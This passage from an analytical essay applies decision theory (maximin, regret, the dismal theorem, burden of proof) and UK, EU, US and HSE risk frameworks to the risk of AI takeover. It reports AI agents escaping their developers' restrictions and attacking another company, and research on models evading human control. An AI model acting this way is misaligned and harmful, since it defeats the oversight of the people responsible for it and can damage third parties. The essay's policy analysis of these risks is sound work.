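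The two rules can also disagree when a precaution might not work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover on its own or die anyway, and the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death scores −12 and the harm to animals −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17, compared with −12 for doing nothing. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because losing a lake that the chemical would have saved has a regret of 7, while harming the animals for no benefit has a regret of 5.

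Restricting AI is similar if it might fail to prevent a takeover, for example because another country builds the dangerous system anyway. The country that restricted AI would then suffer the takeover after losing 40 points of benefits, for a total of −990. Under maximin, that country should not restrict AI at all. Maximin supports giving up benefits for a precaution only if the precaution is sure to avoid the worst case, even though it is often considered the most cautious rule.

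### Whether takeover meets the conditions for maximin

Maximin is clearly a bad rule for everyday decisions, since nobody who followed it would cross a road to collect a prize. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), drawing on John Rawls, therefore limited it to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
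3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The first condition seems to hold for takeover, because the estimates differ so widely. The fourth probably holds for future systems. The evidence for many of the relevant abilities is weak, but AI agents have already escaped their developers' restrictions and attacked another company. It is less clear that any particular model in use today poses a realistic threat of takeover.

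Whether the forgone benefits are small enough depends on the precaution. Society would give up little by having better security at AI companies. A ban lasting decades could mean giving up new medicines, which matter a great deal to people who are ill. If the ban is defended on the grounds that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, the second condition would hold however large the forgone benefits were, and so would no longer rule out any precaution against those outcomes.

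Nearly everyone would find a takeover unacceptable, so the third condition holds for unrestricted AI. But restricted AI might lead to takeover too. Under Steel's stricter summary of Gardiner's conditions, the precaution must be certain to avoid the catastrophe and must require giving up very little. No proposal for preventing takeover offers that certainty.

Steel also objects that cases meeting the conditions are easy ones, in which many other rules would recommend the same thing. These cases therefore don't tell us what to do about a precaution that is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues instead that a collection of practices, such as those used in navigation, captures our intuitions about precaution better than any single rule.

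Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for special precautions against worst cases. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of preventing a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay without good reason when the burdens of a precaution come immediately and the benefits come much later. And sometimes the probabilities are unknown. The first two reasons would apply to AI takeover even if we had a good estimate of its probability. But people can also overreact, and Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) warns against both panic and neglect.

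Irreversibility also favours caution. A takeover is permanent by definition, whereas a government can usually lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. But restrictions can also do permanent harm. People can die waiting for a treatment that a restriction delayed, and a rule that lets only one company build advanced AI might give that company enough power to keep the rule in place.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

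The economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme outcomes can dominate a decision even for people who calculate expected values. A simple version of the idea starts from the formula for the expected size of a loss L:

E(L) = ∫₀^∞ P(L > x) dx

Here P(L > x) is the chance that the loss is larger than x. If a loss ten times as large is always 100 times less likely, the expected loss is finite. But if it is only ten times less likely, each tenfold increase in x adds the same amount to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite, like the expected payoff of the St Petersburg game.

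*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that we should assign a higher probability to extreme outcomes when our knowledge is limited. Suppose some quantity follows a bell curve. If we know its average and standard deviation exactly, the chance that it exceeds the average by more than five standard deviations is about 1 in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate both from six observations, the chance that the next observation exceeds our estimated average by more than five estimated standard deviations is about 1 in 350. Large losses are much harder to dismiss in the second case because our estimate of the spread may be too low. There are no past cases of AI takeover from which to estimate anything.

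Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman had made an important point about how to choose probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. It doesn't apply, for instance, if there is a maximum possible loss. The loss from an AI takeover is at most eight billion lives if we count only people alive today, but the maximum is far higher, and unknown, if we also count future generations.

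Setting a maximum possible loss makes the expected loss finite, but it may still be hard to estimate. Suppose every loss is at least one unit, and the chance of a loss exceeding a given size falls by a factor of ten each time that size grows by a factor of 100. With a maximum of one million units, the expected loss is about 2,000. With a maximum of one billion, it is about 63,000. The estimate depends mostly on the maximum, which someone has to choose with very little evidence.

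The theorem doesn't show that governments should spend without limit on preventing takeover. If every policy leaves some chance of an unlimited loss, every policy has an infinite expected loss, and we can't use expected loss to choose among them. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. He seems right about one of those ideas, that an analysis ignoring the most extreme outcomes may ignore most of what matters.

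### What "we cannot rule it out" can justify

If a bare possibility were enough to justify action, governments would have to guard against every imagined danger at once. Nobody can prove, for example, that a future video game won't hypnotise its players into starting a war. Governments would also have to consider that holding back AI could lead to catastrophe, such as a plague that only advanced AI could have stopped.

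The philosopher David Resnik proposes taking reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, for example that it fits with what we know or that similar things have happened before. A plausible threat can still be very improbable.

Prerequisite capabilities help make takeover plausible in this sense because they break a vague fear into steps that researchers can investigate, such as whether an AI system can work for a long time without help, avoid oversight and gain access to important computers. Researchers have found at least partial versions of these abilities, while nobody has found anything similar for the hypnotic video game. The case for worrying about an active takeover would be weaker if AI systems had made no progress on long tasks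 since 2023. For a gradual takeover through overreliance, better evidence would be whether hospitals and banks could still operate without their AI systems.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, offer a way to include this in a decision without giving takeover a probability. In standard decision theory, a possibility is either on the list or not. They instead give each possible state of the world s a degree of membership μ(s) between 0 and 1, which reflects how seriously to take it as a possibility. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1. The person deciding then chooses the option for which the largest value of

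μ(s) × regret in state s

is smallest. In the table above, suppose the safe state has a membership of 1 and the dangerous state has a membership of μ. Restricting the technology has a weighted regret of 40 and not restricting it has one of 1,000μ, so the government should restrict it if μ is above 0.04. A danger with no known mechanism would have a membership near zero and would hardly affect the decision.

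The same approach doesn't work well with maximin. If all the payoffs are positive, multiplying a payoff by a membership of zero makes it the lowest one, so an impossible state becomes the worst case for every option. Dominitz and Manski also have no established method for choosing the memberships, and they plan to study whether real decision makers find the idea useful. Two people who put μ at 0.01 and 0.1 would still disagree about the restriction, but they would know that their different values of μ were the reason.

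Putting the burden of proof on AI developers means they must show, to some agreed standard, that their system is safe enough. They don't have to prove that takeover is impossible, which nobody could do. If products are legal until someone else proves them dangerous, companies have a reason not to look for dangers. This matters especially for AI because the companies hold most of the relevant data and can decide what outsiders see.

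The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden of proof. People who want to regulate an activity would have to provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and people who want to carry it out would have to provide information about it. For AI, critics could be asked to describe a credible route to takeover, and developers to show that their model can't follow it or that their safeguards would stop it.

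### When precautions have dangers of their own

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle leads "in no directions at all". Every option carries some risk, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. But in *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that it makes sense to pay to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism.

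A common reply is that the principle should apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This reply works for many chemicals, where a ban might cost money but wouldn't cause a catastrophe. It works less well for AI takeover, because a badly designed restriction could make takeover more likely, for instance by moving AI development to a country with weaker safeguards.

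Requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Steel points out, the evidence that a precaution is harmful might also reach that minimum. He instead proposes two requirements that together make a precaution proportionate to the threat. *Consistency* means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

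The rule "if a policy could possibly lead to takeover, governments must not adopt it" can't justify a national ban on AI development. The rule counts against allowing development, but it also counts against the ban, which could possibly lead to takeover by moving development abroad.

A narrower rule might be "if tests show that a model can get around its developer's controls, the developer must isolate it until outsiders have examined it". No test has shown that isolating a model helps AI systems to get around controls, so the rule meets the consistency requirement. If isolation protected people as well as a ban on training such models and cost less, it would be the more efficient precaution.

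People could still try to write the rule to support the policy they already prefer. Steel limits this by having them first choose a safety target, then the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

Buchak would replace the strong principle with a rule that gives extra weight to worse outcomes but still counts better ones. In one of her examples, a cautious person weights the better outcome by the square of its probability and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. If a technology has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the weight on the dangerous outcome rises from 2% to about 4%.

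| | Ordinary expected value | Value with extra weight on the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the technology | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| Don't restrict it | 79.0 | 58.4 |

With these payoffs, the extra caution is just enough to make restriction the better choice. Buchak thinks governments should be this cautious on behalf of future people, because we don't know how much risk those people would accept and shouldn't expose them to risks that some reasonable people would refuse. But if the unrestricted technology's benefits were large enough, not restricting it would be the better choice.

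This approach needs a probability, so it can't replace a rule for cases where the odds are unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes: we dislike unclear probabilities, and worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are clear. It argues that the second is a better foundation for the precautionary principle. In this example, the second reason would lead a cautious person to restrict AI when the probability of takeover is about 1.9%, rather than 3.8%, but forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of each threshold.

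### Acting too early or waiting for evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Waiting is even more of a problem with takeover risk, because only an actual takeover would be fully conclusive evidence that one can happen.

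Regulators can reduce the dilemma by paying now for the ability to act later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommends that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood buy an "option" to prevent it later, as an investor might pay a small amount now for the right to buy shares in the future. For AI, such an option might consist of trained inspectors, legal access to data centres and a tested procedure for shutting a model down.

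The other way is to buy information. Suppose a perfect test could tell the government in the table whether the technology was dangerous before it had to decide. The government would restrict the technology only if it was dangerous. If we compare this with the best choice it could make without the test, the test is worth:

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Best choice without the test | Value of the test |
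|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Don't restrict | 1.2 points |
| 2% | Don't restrict | 20 points |
| 20% | Restrict | 32 points |

People who disagree completely about whether to restrict the technology can therefore agree to pay for the test, as long as it costs less than 1.2 points. No real test is perfect, however. With a 2% chance of danger, a test that caught 80% of dangerous technologies and gave false alarms for 10% of safe ones would be worth about 12 points, compared with 20 for a perfect test. A test is worth nothing if the government couldn't restrict the technology after a bad result, so the test and the power to restrict are worth much more together than separately.

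Uuk and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that weak evidence of abilities that could lead to catastrophe is a reason to look for better evidence, not to dismiss the danger. Regulators shouldn't demand equally mature evidence for every kind of risk, but they shouldn't take resources away from risks with stronger evidence either. Tests of persuasion and self-replication are worth running partly because they help to detect human misuse of AI. Monitoring AI systems after release is necessary but not enough, since people might not notice the most severe failures or be able to recover from them.

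Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would change their policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares planning for advanced AI with planning for a war over Taiwan, which defence officials do without first agreeing on how likely the war is. The report, which language models mostly drafted under the direction of RAND researchers, suggests specific triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. If progress is fast, annual reviews would be too slow to catch these changes.

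A trigger does little good if the government has no response ready. The government could pass a law now requiring developers to isolate certain models once the trigger occurred. The requirement would expire after two years unless parliament renewed it. The expiry date would make an ineffective rule easier to remove, but it would also give companies a scheduled chance to lobby against a good one.

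## How governments weigh unlikely catastrophes

Governments routinely prepare for disasters that will probably not happen in the next few years, such as pandemics and national power cuts. The UK gives an unusually clear account of how it does this in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. The method works well enough for floods and terrorist attacks, but less well for events that are both very unlikely and worse than anything on record.

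### How the UK scores a risk

Every risk on the register gets two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the process, which has four main steps:

1. *Describe a reasonable worst-case scenario.* This is the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the scenario has up to half the population falling ill.
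2. *Estimate its likelihood.* This is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks such as cyberattacks, the period is two years, because those threats can change much faster.
3. *Score its impact.* Officials consider seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences determine the score, and 5 means catastrophic.
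4. *Compare it with other risks.* Experts from inside and outside government challenge the assessment, and officials plot the two scores on a grid.

Each risk belongs to one government department, which is responsible for the scores. The expert panels have independent chairs, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

Under internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials should assess a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk, so that they don't compare the best case for one danger with the worst case for another. They should also draw on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent when they write the scenarios.

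The likelihood bands are the same in the 2025 and 2026 editions. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) also matches them to the standard phrases that British intelligence analysts use:

| Score | Chance within the period | Analysts' phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | Anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" |
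| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

The top likelihood band starts as low as 25% because everything on the register is fairly unlikely. A new pandemic, one of the country's most serious risks, scores 4 for likelihood, which analysts call "highly unlikely". The UK Government Office for Science used the same phrase about existential risk from AI in 2023. A reader who knew the official scale could have taken this to mean a 5–25% chance, which the office almost certainly didn't intend.

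For malicious risks, analysts consider an attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. These factors resemble the propensity, capability and deployment environment that Bengio and colleagues use to analyse loss of control. The UK could therefore assess a hostile AI system much as it assesses a hostile state. It is less clear how the UK would classify an AI system that causes a disaster nobody intended, and the score could depend on whether the risk is assessed over two years or five.

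### Where takeover would fall on the grid

The register contains no likelihood score for AI takeover, but the table shows where published estimates of AI catastrophe would fall. It assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the estimates for 2100 cover the period starting in 2023.

| Estimate | Chance in two years | Chance in five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 |
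| Extinction: 3% by 2100 (AI specialists) | 0.08% | Just under 0.2% | 1 |
| Existential catastrophe: 20% by 2100 (concerned forecasters) | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2 or 3 |
| Extinction: 10% within ten years (the lower end of Hubinger's estimate) | 2.1% | 5.1% | 3 or 4 |

Someone who expects most of the danger to come after 2035 would give lower figures for the next five years. A short assessment period makes any growing risk look small until it is close, which is a problem if preparing for it takes longer than five years.

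Takeover could be on the register even with a low likelihood score, because the grid has a square for catastrophic risks with less than a 0.2% chance of happening. But the lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, so a chance of 1 in 600 gets the same score as a chance of 1 in 600 million. The highest impact band also covers a wide range, since it has no upper limit. In the 2026 edition, the government raised the impact of a major failure of the water supply to 5, the same score that human extinction would get.

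Suppose two disasters each have a 0.1% chance of happening in the UK, but one would kill 100,000 people and the other all 69 million. The expected deaths are 100 and 69,000, yet both disasters would fall in the same square of the grid. The grid is a reasonable way to sort ordinary emergencies, but it can't show whether an extreme one deserves a hundred times as much effort as another in the same square.

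When officials choose a scenario to score, they exclude some of the danger. If they leave out the highly unlikely versions of a pandemic, the score doesn't account for a disease that kills most people. This is sensible for deciding how many hospital beds or vaccines to have ready, but an assessment of existential risk is entirely about the extreme version.

### The House of Lords' criticism

A House of Lords committee made a broader case against this kind of scoring in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It argued that the UK system dealt poorly with rare but devastating events. Their likelihood is very hard to estimate, and they tend to rank low when a government ranks risks partly by likelihood. The assessment then also looked only two years ahead and treated risks largely as separate events, even though one disaster can set off another.

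The committee wanted the government to pay more attention to the country's vulnerability. For instance, engineers can find out which hospitals would stop working without a network, even if nobody knows the chance of a national communications failure. This approach would also be useful for AI, since officials can examine how far a power company depends on AI systems without first agreeing on the probability of takeover.

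Covid-19 showed how a single scenario can mislead planners. The UK already had a pandemic on its list of risks, with a high score, but it based its reasonable worst case on influenza and so prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic. The Cabinet Office says the government has since widened its approach to include all five routes by which diseases spread.

The government has fixed some of the problems the committee raised. It now assesses non-malicious risks over five years, lets officials update individual risks as evidence changes, and analyses longer-term dangers separately. It still leaves out highly unlikely extremes.

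Governments have good reason to ask for data and precedents. Without some limit, anyone could add a more terrible scenario to the list, and officials would be in the position of Pascal with his mugger. Asking for evidence also helps to stop departments from inflating their own risks to get money. But requiring precedents excludes all unprecedented dangers, even those for which there is other evidence, such as tests of what AI systems can do.

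The government partly addresses this by preparing for consequences that many disasters share. A plan for restoring electricity, or for running hospitals without computers, helps whether the cause is a storm, a hostile state or an AI system. Such plans could be very valuable in what Stix and colleagues call a bounded loss of control, where people eventually recover. They are of little use after a takeover, when there may be no government left to carry them out. Nearly all the benefit therefore has to come from preventing a takeover, but the register exists mainly to plan responses.

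### AI in the 2026 register

The government added seven risks in July 2026. The UK government's guide describes them as:

- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- disruption of data infrastructure from other causes
- a "digital resilience failure", based partly on the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in British democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
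- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

Defence Online (2026) also counts a cyberattack on police systems among the new risks, though the guide's list of changes doesn't mention one. AI could make several of the seven more likely or more harmful, and the guide notes that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier to launch. None of the seven is a loss of control over AI itself. The register came out two days before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents.

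The UK government treats AI as a *chronic* risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks separately from the *acute* risks in the register, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI.

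Officials don't score the chronic risks for likelihood because, according to the analysis, their systemic and enduring nature makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". They instead use scenarios, workshops and maps of how one risk affects another. The chapter on AI discusses biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, cyberattacks, bioweapons and an arms race between countries. It mentions that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it doesn't discuss loss of control.

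This omission is a little surprising, because the Government Office for Science helped develop the analysis and had written the 2023 paper on existential risk. The AI chapter cites that paper, but for the tasks AI systems can perform.

The division into acute and chronic risks suits some routes to takeover better than others. Gradual overreliance on AI closely fits the definition of a chronic risk, while a system that escapes its developer's control and attacks the power grid would be an acute one. A takeover could also begin as a chronic risk and end as an acute one, if people came to depend on AI over many years and then lost control within days. The government requires departments to explain how chronic risks affect acute events each time they update the register, so there is a procedure for identifying such a combination. But as long as loss of control is not listed among the acute risks,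 nobody has to write a worst-case scenario for it or publish a score.

In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis made no commitment either way in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He said that the government already treats AI as a chronic risk and that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. Officials have therefore thought about the danger in some detail, but Jarvis gave no likelihood, impact score or description of the scenarios.

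A second question was about how the government coordinates its preparations for a loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in March (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said that many experts take the possibility seriously, and described research by the AI Security Institute on whether models can evade human control and how often they misbehave. The Institute also supports the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. His answer about research was decent, but he named no mechanism for coordinating departments in an emergency, which was the subject of the question.

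Narayan added that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps, which runs straight into the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe.

The government is putting about £1 billion into health protection measures under its new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion into a network of biosecurity centres, according to Defence Online. These figures aren't directly comparable with the £27 million, which is a small part of what the UK spends on AI safety because the AI Security Institute has its own budget. Pandemics also have an obvious precedent and a likelihood score of 4. Still, it is much easier for a department to ask for money for a risk that has an official score than for one that doesn't.

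### How the official UK line changed

In October 2023, the Government Office for Science reported that many experts saw a very low likelihood of existential risk from AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in a speech that month that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most extreme and unlikely cases, but that people didn't need to lose sleep over it. In early 2025, the next government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more emphasis to crime and national security.

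In an answer in March 2026, Narayan no longer described the possibility as unlikely, but didn't call it likely either. In September, after Evan Hubinger warned about extinction, opposition leaders raised the subject in parliament. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help to keep people safe. He had also given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table.

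The language changed much more on 30 November 2026, when Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' committees. He relied on de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a letter from the Institute's two directors that the government published that afternoon. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter made three main points:

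- The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".
- If nothing changes, AI could become more capable faster than people learn to supervise and control it. The directors believed this but were "highly uncertain" about it.
- Current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

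ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own used to double every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. At the old rate, the length would grow almost threefold in a year, compared with more than fivefold if it doubled every five months. However, this trend measures cyber skills and is much less direct evidence about whether AI research can continue without people.

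UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises a Politico report, adds that the signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once the process has begun. If that is right, a government that planned to wait for those signs before acting might see them too late.

Burnham said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement while the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for the agreement: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve good purposes. Burnham also said the world could not wait until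 the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

The change may mean less than it seems to, because the 2023 paper was about extinction and the collapse of society, while the 2026 letter was about AI capabilities advancing faster than the ability to control them, a much broader danger that need not end in takeover. Neither gave a probability. Someone could agree with the whole letter and still think takeover is very unlikely, for instance because they expect companies to stop in time.

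The gap in evidence that officials describe has changed. In 2023, they said there wasn't enough evidence to rule out the danger, and in 2026 they said there wasn't reliable evidence that the safeguards would work on much more capable systems. Companies are actively building this technology, and the later statement implies that someone should produce the missing evidence before those systems are built.

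The response so far has been negotiation, research and a new committee, none of which requires developers to do anything. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, among other duties. It may reduce the damage an AI system can do to them, but it isn't a law about controlling AI.

### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

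The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to consider AI takeover. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

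Developers who sign must assess four named risks for each relevant model: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Even a developer that considers the chance of losing control negligible must analyze it before concluding that the risk is acceptable. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to review by the EU's AI Office, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

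California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a different approach and sets a numerical threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of behaviour:

- expert-level help with making or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
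- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of the developer or user

The largest developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. An active takeover would easily meet the definition. Gradual disempowerment probably wouldn't, because it would involve no single incident and the AI might never evade anybody's control. The law sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "foreseeable and material". A company that puts the chance of takeover at 1 in 10,000 would have to decide for itself whether that risk is material, and the size of the harm would be a good reason to decide that it is.

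In the United States, a federal law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, puts duties on the government for catastrophes of this size. It covers events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Officials must assess these risks and include expert estimates for the next 30 years, a much longer period than the UK register uses. A constant risk of 0.02% in five years comes to about 0.12% in 30, which is still small but harder to overlook at the bottom of a scale.

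RAND carried out the assessment and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and severe climate change. RAND could use physical records of past events to assess asteroids and volcanoes, but it faced far greater uncertainty with AI. It treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. That approach is defensible for a danger without precedents, but it is least informative about the case in which AI itself is the danger.

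The White House has prioritized keeping the American lead in AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing regulations that might slow development. It also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and weapons, and support research on controlling AI and understanding how it works. Since then, the administration has favored voluntary commitments by companies over legal duties, and no general federal law requires a developer to assess the risk of losing control of its AI.

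| | What counts | How it treats probability | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register | Acute risks with a substantial national impact | Bands, over two or five years | Government departments |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control, as a named risk | The developer assesses it and sets criteria for acceptance | Developers that sign |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material", with no number | Developers of frontier models |
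| US Act of 2022 | Serious harm to civilisation worldwide | Expert estimates over 30 years | The federal government |

None of these rules specifies how likely a takeover would have to be before a government must stop it, although safety regulators set such limits for other dangers.

### A comparison with industrial safety

The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, explained how it judges risks in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For members of the public exposed to an industrial hazard, it treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the highest tolerable risk and a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

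Consider the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, it gives

0.0038 / 77 ≈ 0.00005 per year,

or about 5 in 100,000. Extinction kills everyone, so this is also each person's annual risk of dying in this way. It is half of HSE's limit and about 50 times the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Each person's risk per year | By HSE's standards |
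|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI specialists) | 40 in 100,000 | About four times the limit |
| 0.77% | 10 in 100,000 | At the limit |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 5 in 100,000 | Tolerable only if further reductions would cost far too much |
| 0.0077% | 0.1 in 100,000 | The highest risk that is broadly acceptable |

Even a fairly sceptical group's estimate is therefore well above the level at which a safety regulator would stop asking for improvements. The risk would count as broadly acceptable only if the chance of extinction by 2100 were below about 1 in 13,000.

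The calculation assumes that the forecasters are right and that the risk is the same every year. If the whole 0.38% risk fell within one decade, the annual risk in that decade would be about 38 in 100,000, almost four times the limit. The calculation also counts only deaths from extinction, so it leaves out AI disasters that kill some people and takeovers that kill nobody.

The comparison is imperfect for other reasons too. HSE's limits are for hazards such as chemical plants, where engineers can estimate the chance of a leak from records of failed valves and pipes. They can't estimate the chance of takeover in that way, so comparing it with the limits is less reliable. The limits also apply to the risk from a particular activity, while the 0.38% covers every AI system that anyone in the world might build before 2100. A single company's share could be much smaller. If 100 companies contributed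 equally, each would add 0.05 in 100,000 a year, which is within the broadly acceptable range, although the total risk would be unchanged.

The limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people die together. An annual risk of 5 in 100,000 could mean that about 3,400 people in the UK die each year in separate accidents, or that there is a 5 in 100,000 chance each year that everyone dies at once. Most people would consider the second much worse, because nobody would be left to recover or have children.

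HSE has a separate guideline for large accidents, under which a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 a year of an accident that kills at least 50 people is intolerable. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about 1 in 7 billion a year for an event that killed all 69 million people in the UK. The superforecasters' estimate is more than 300,000 times that limit. However, HSE never meant the guideline for events on this scale, and no one could show that a new technology met such a limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would always be far greater than 1 in 7 billion.

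The benefits differ as well. A chemical plant provides jobs and products, and if it closes, another can usually replace it. Advanced AI might prevent a great many deaths, and HSE's limits on the risk to individuals don't account for lives that an activity saves elsewhere. So a government might reasonably tolerate more risk from AI, as people do when they accept a dangerous operation that could cure them.

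HSE can also order a dangerous plant to stop work. The British government has no such power over a model trained in California or Shenzhen, though people in Britain would still bear the risk from it.
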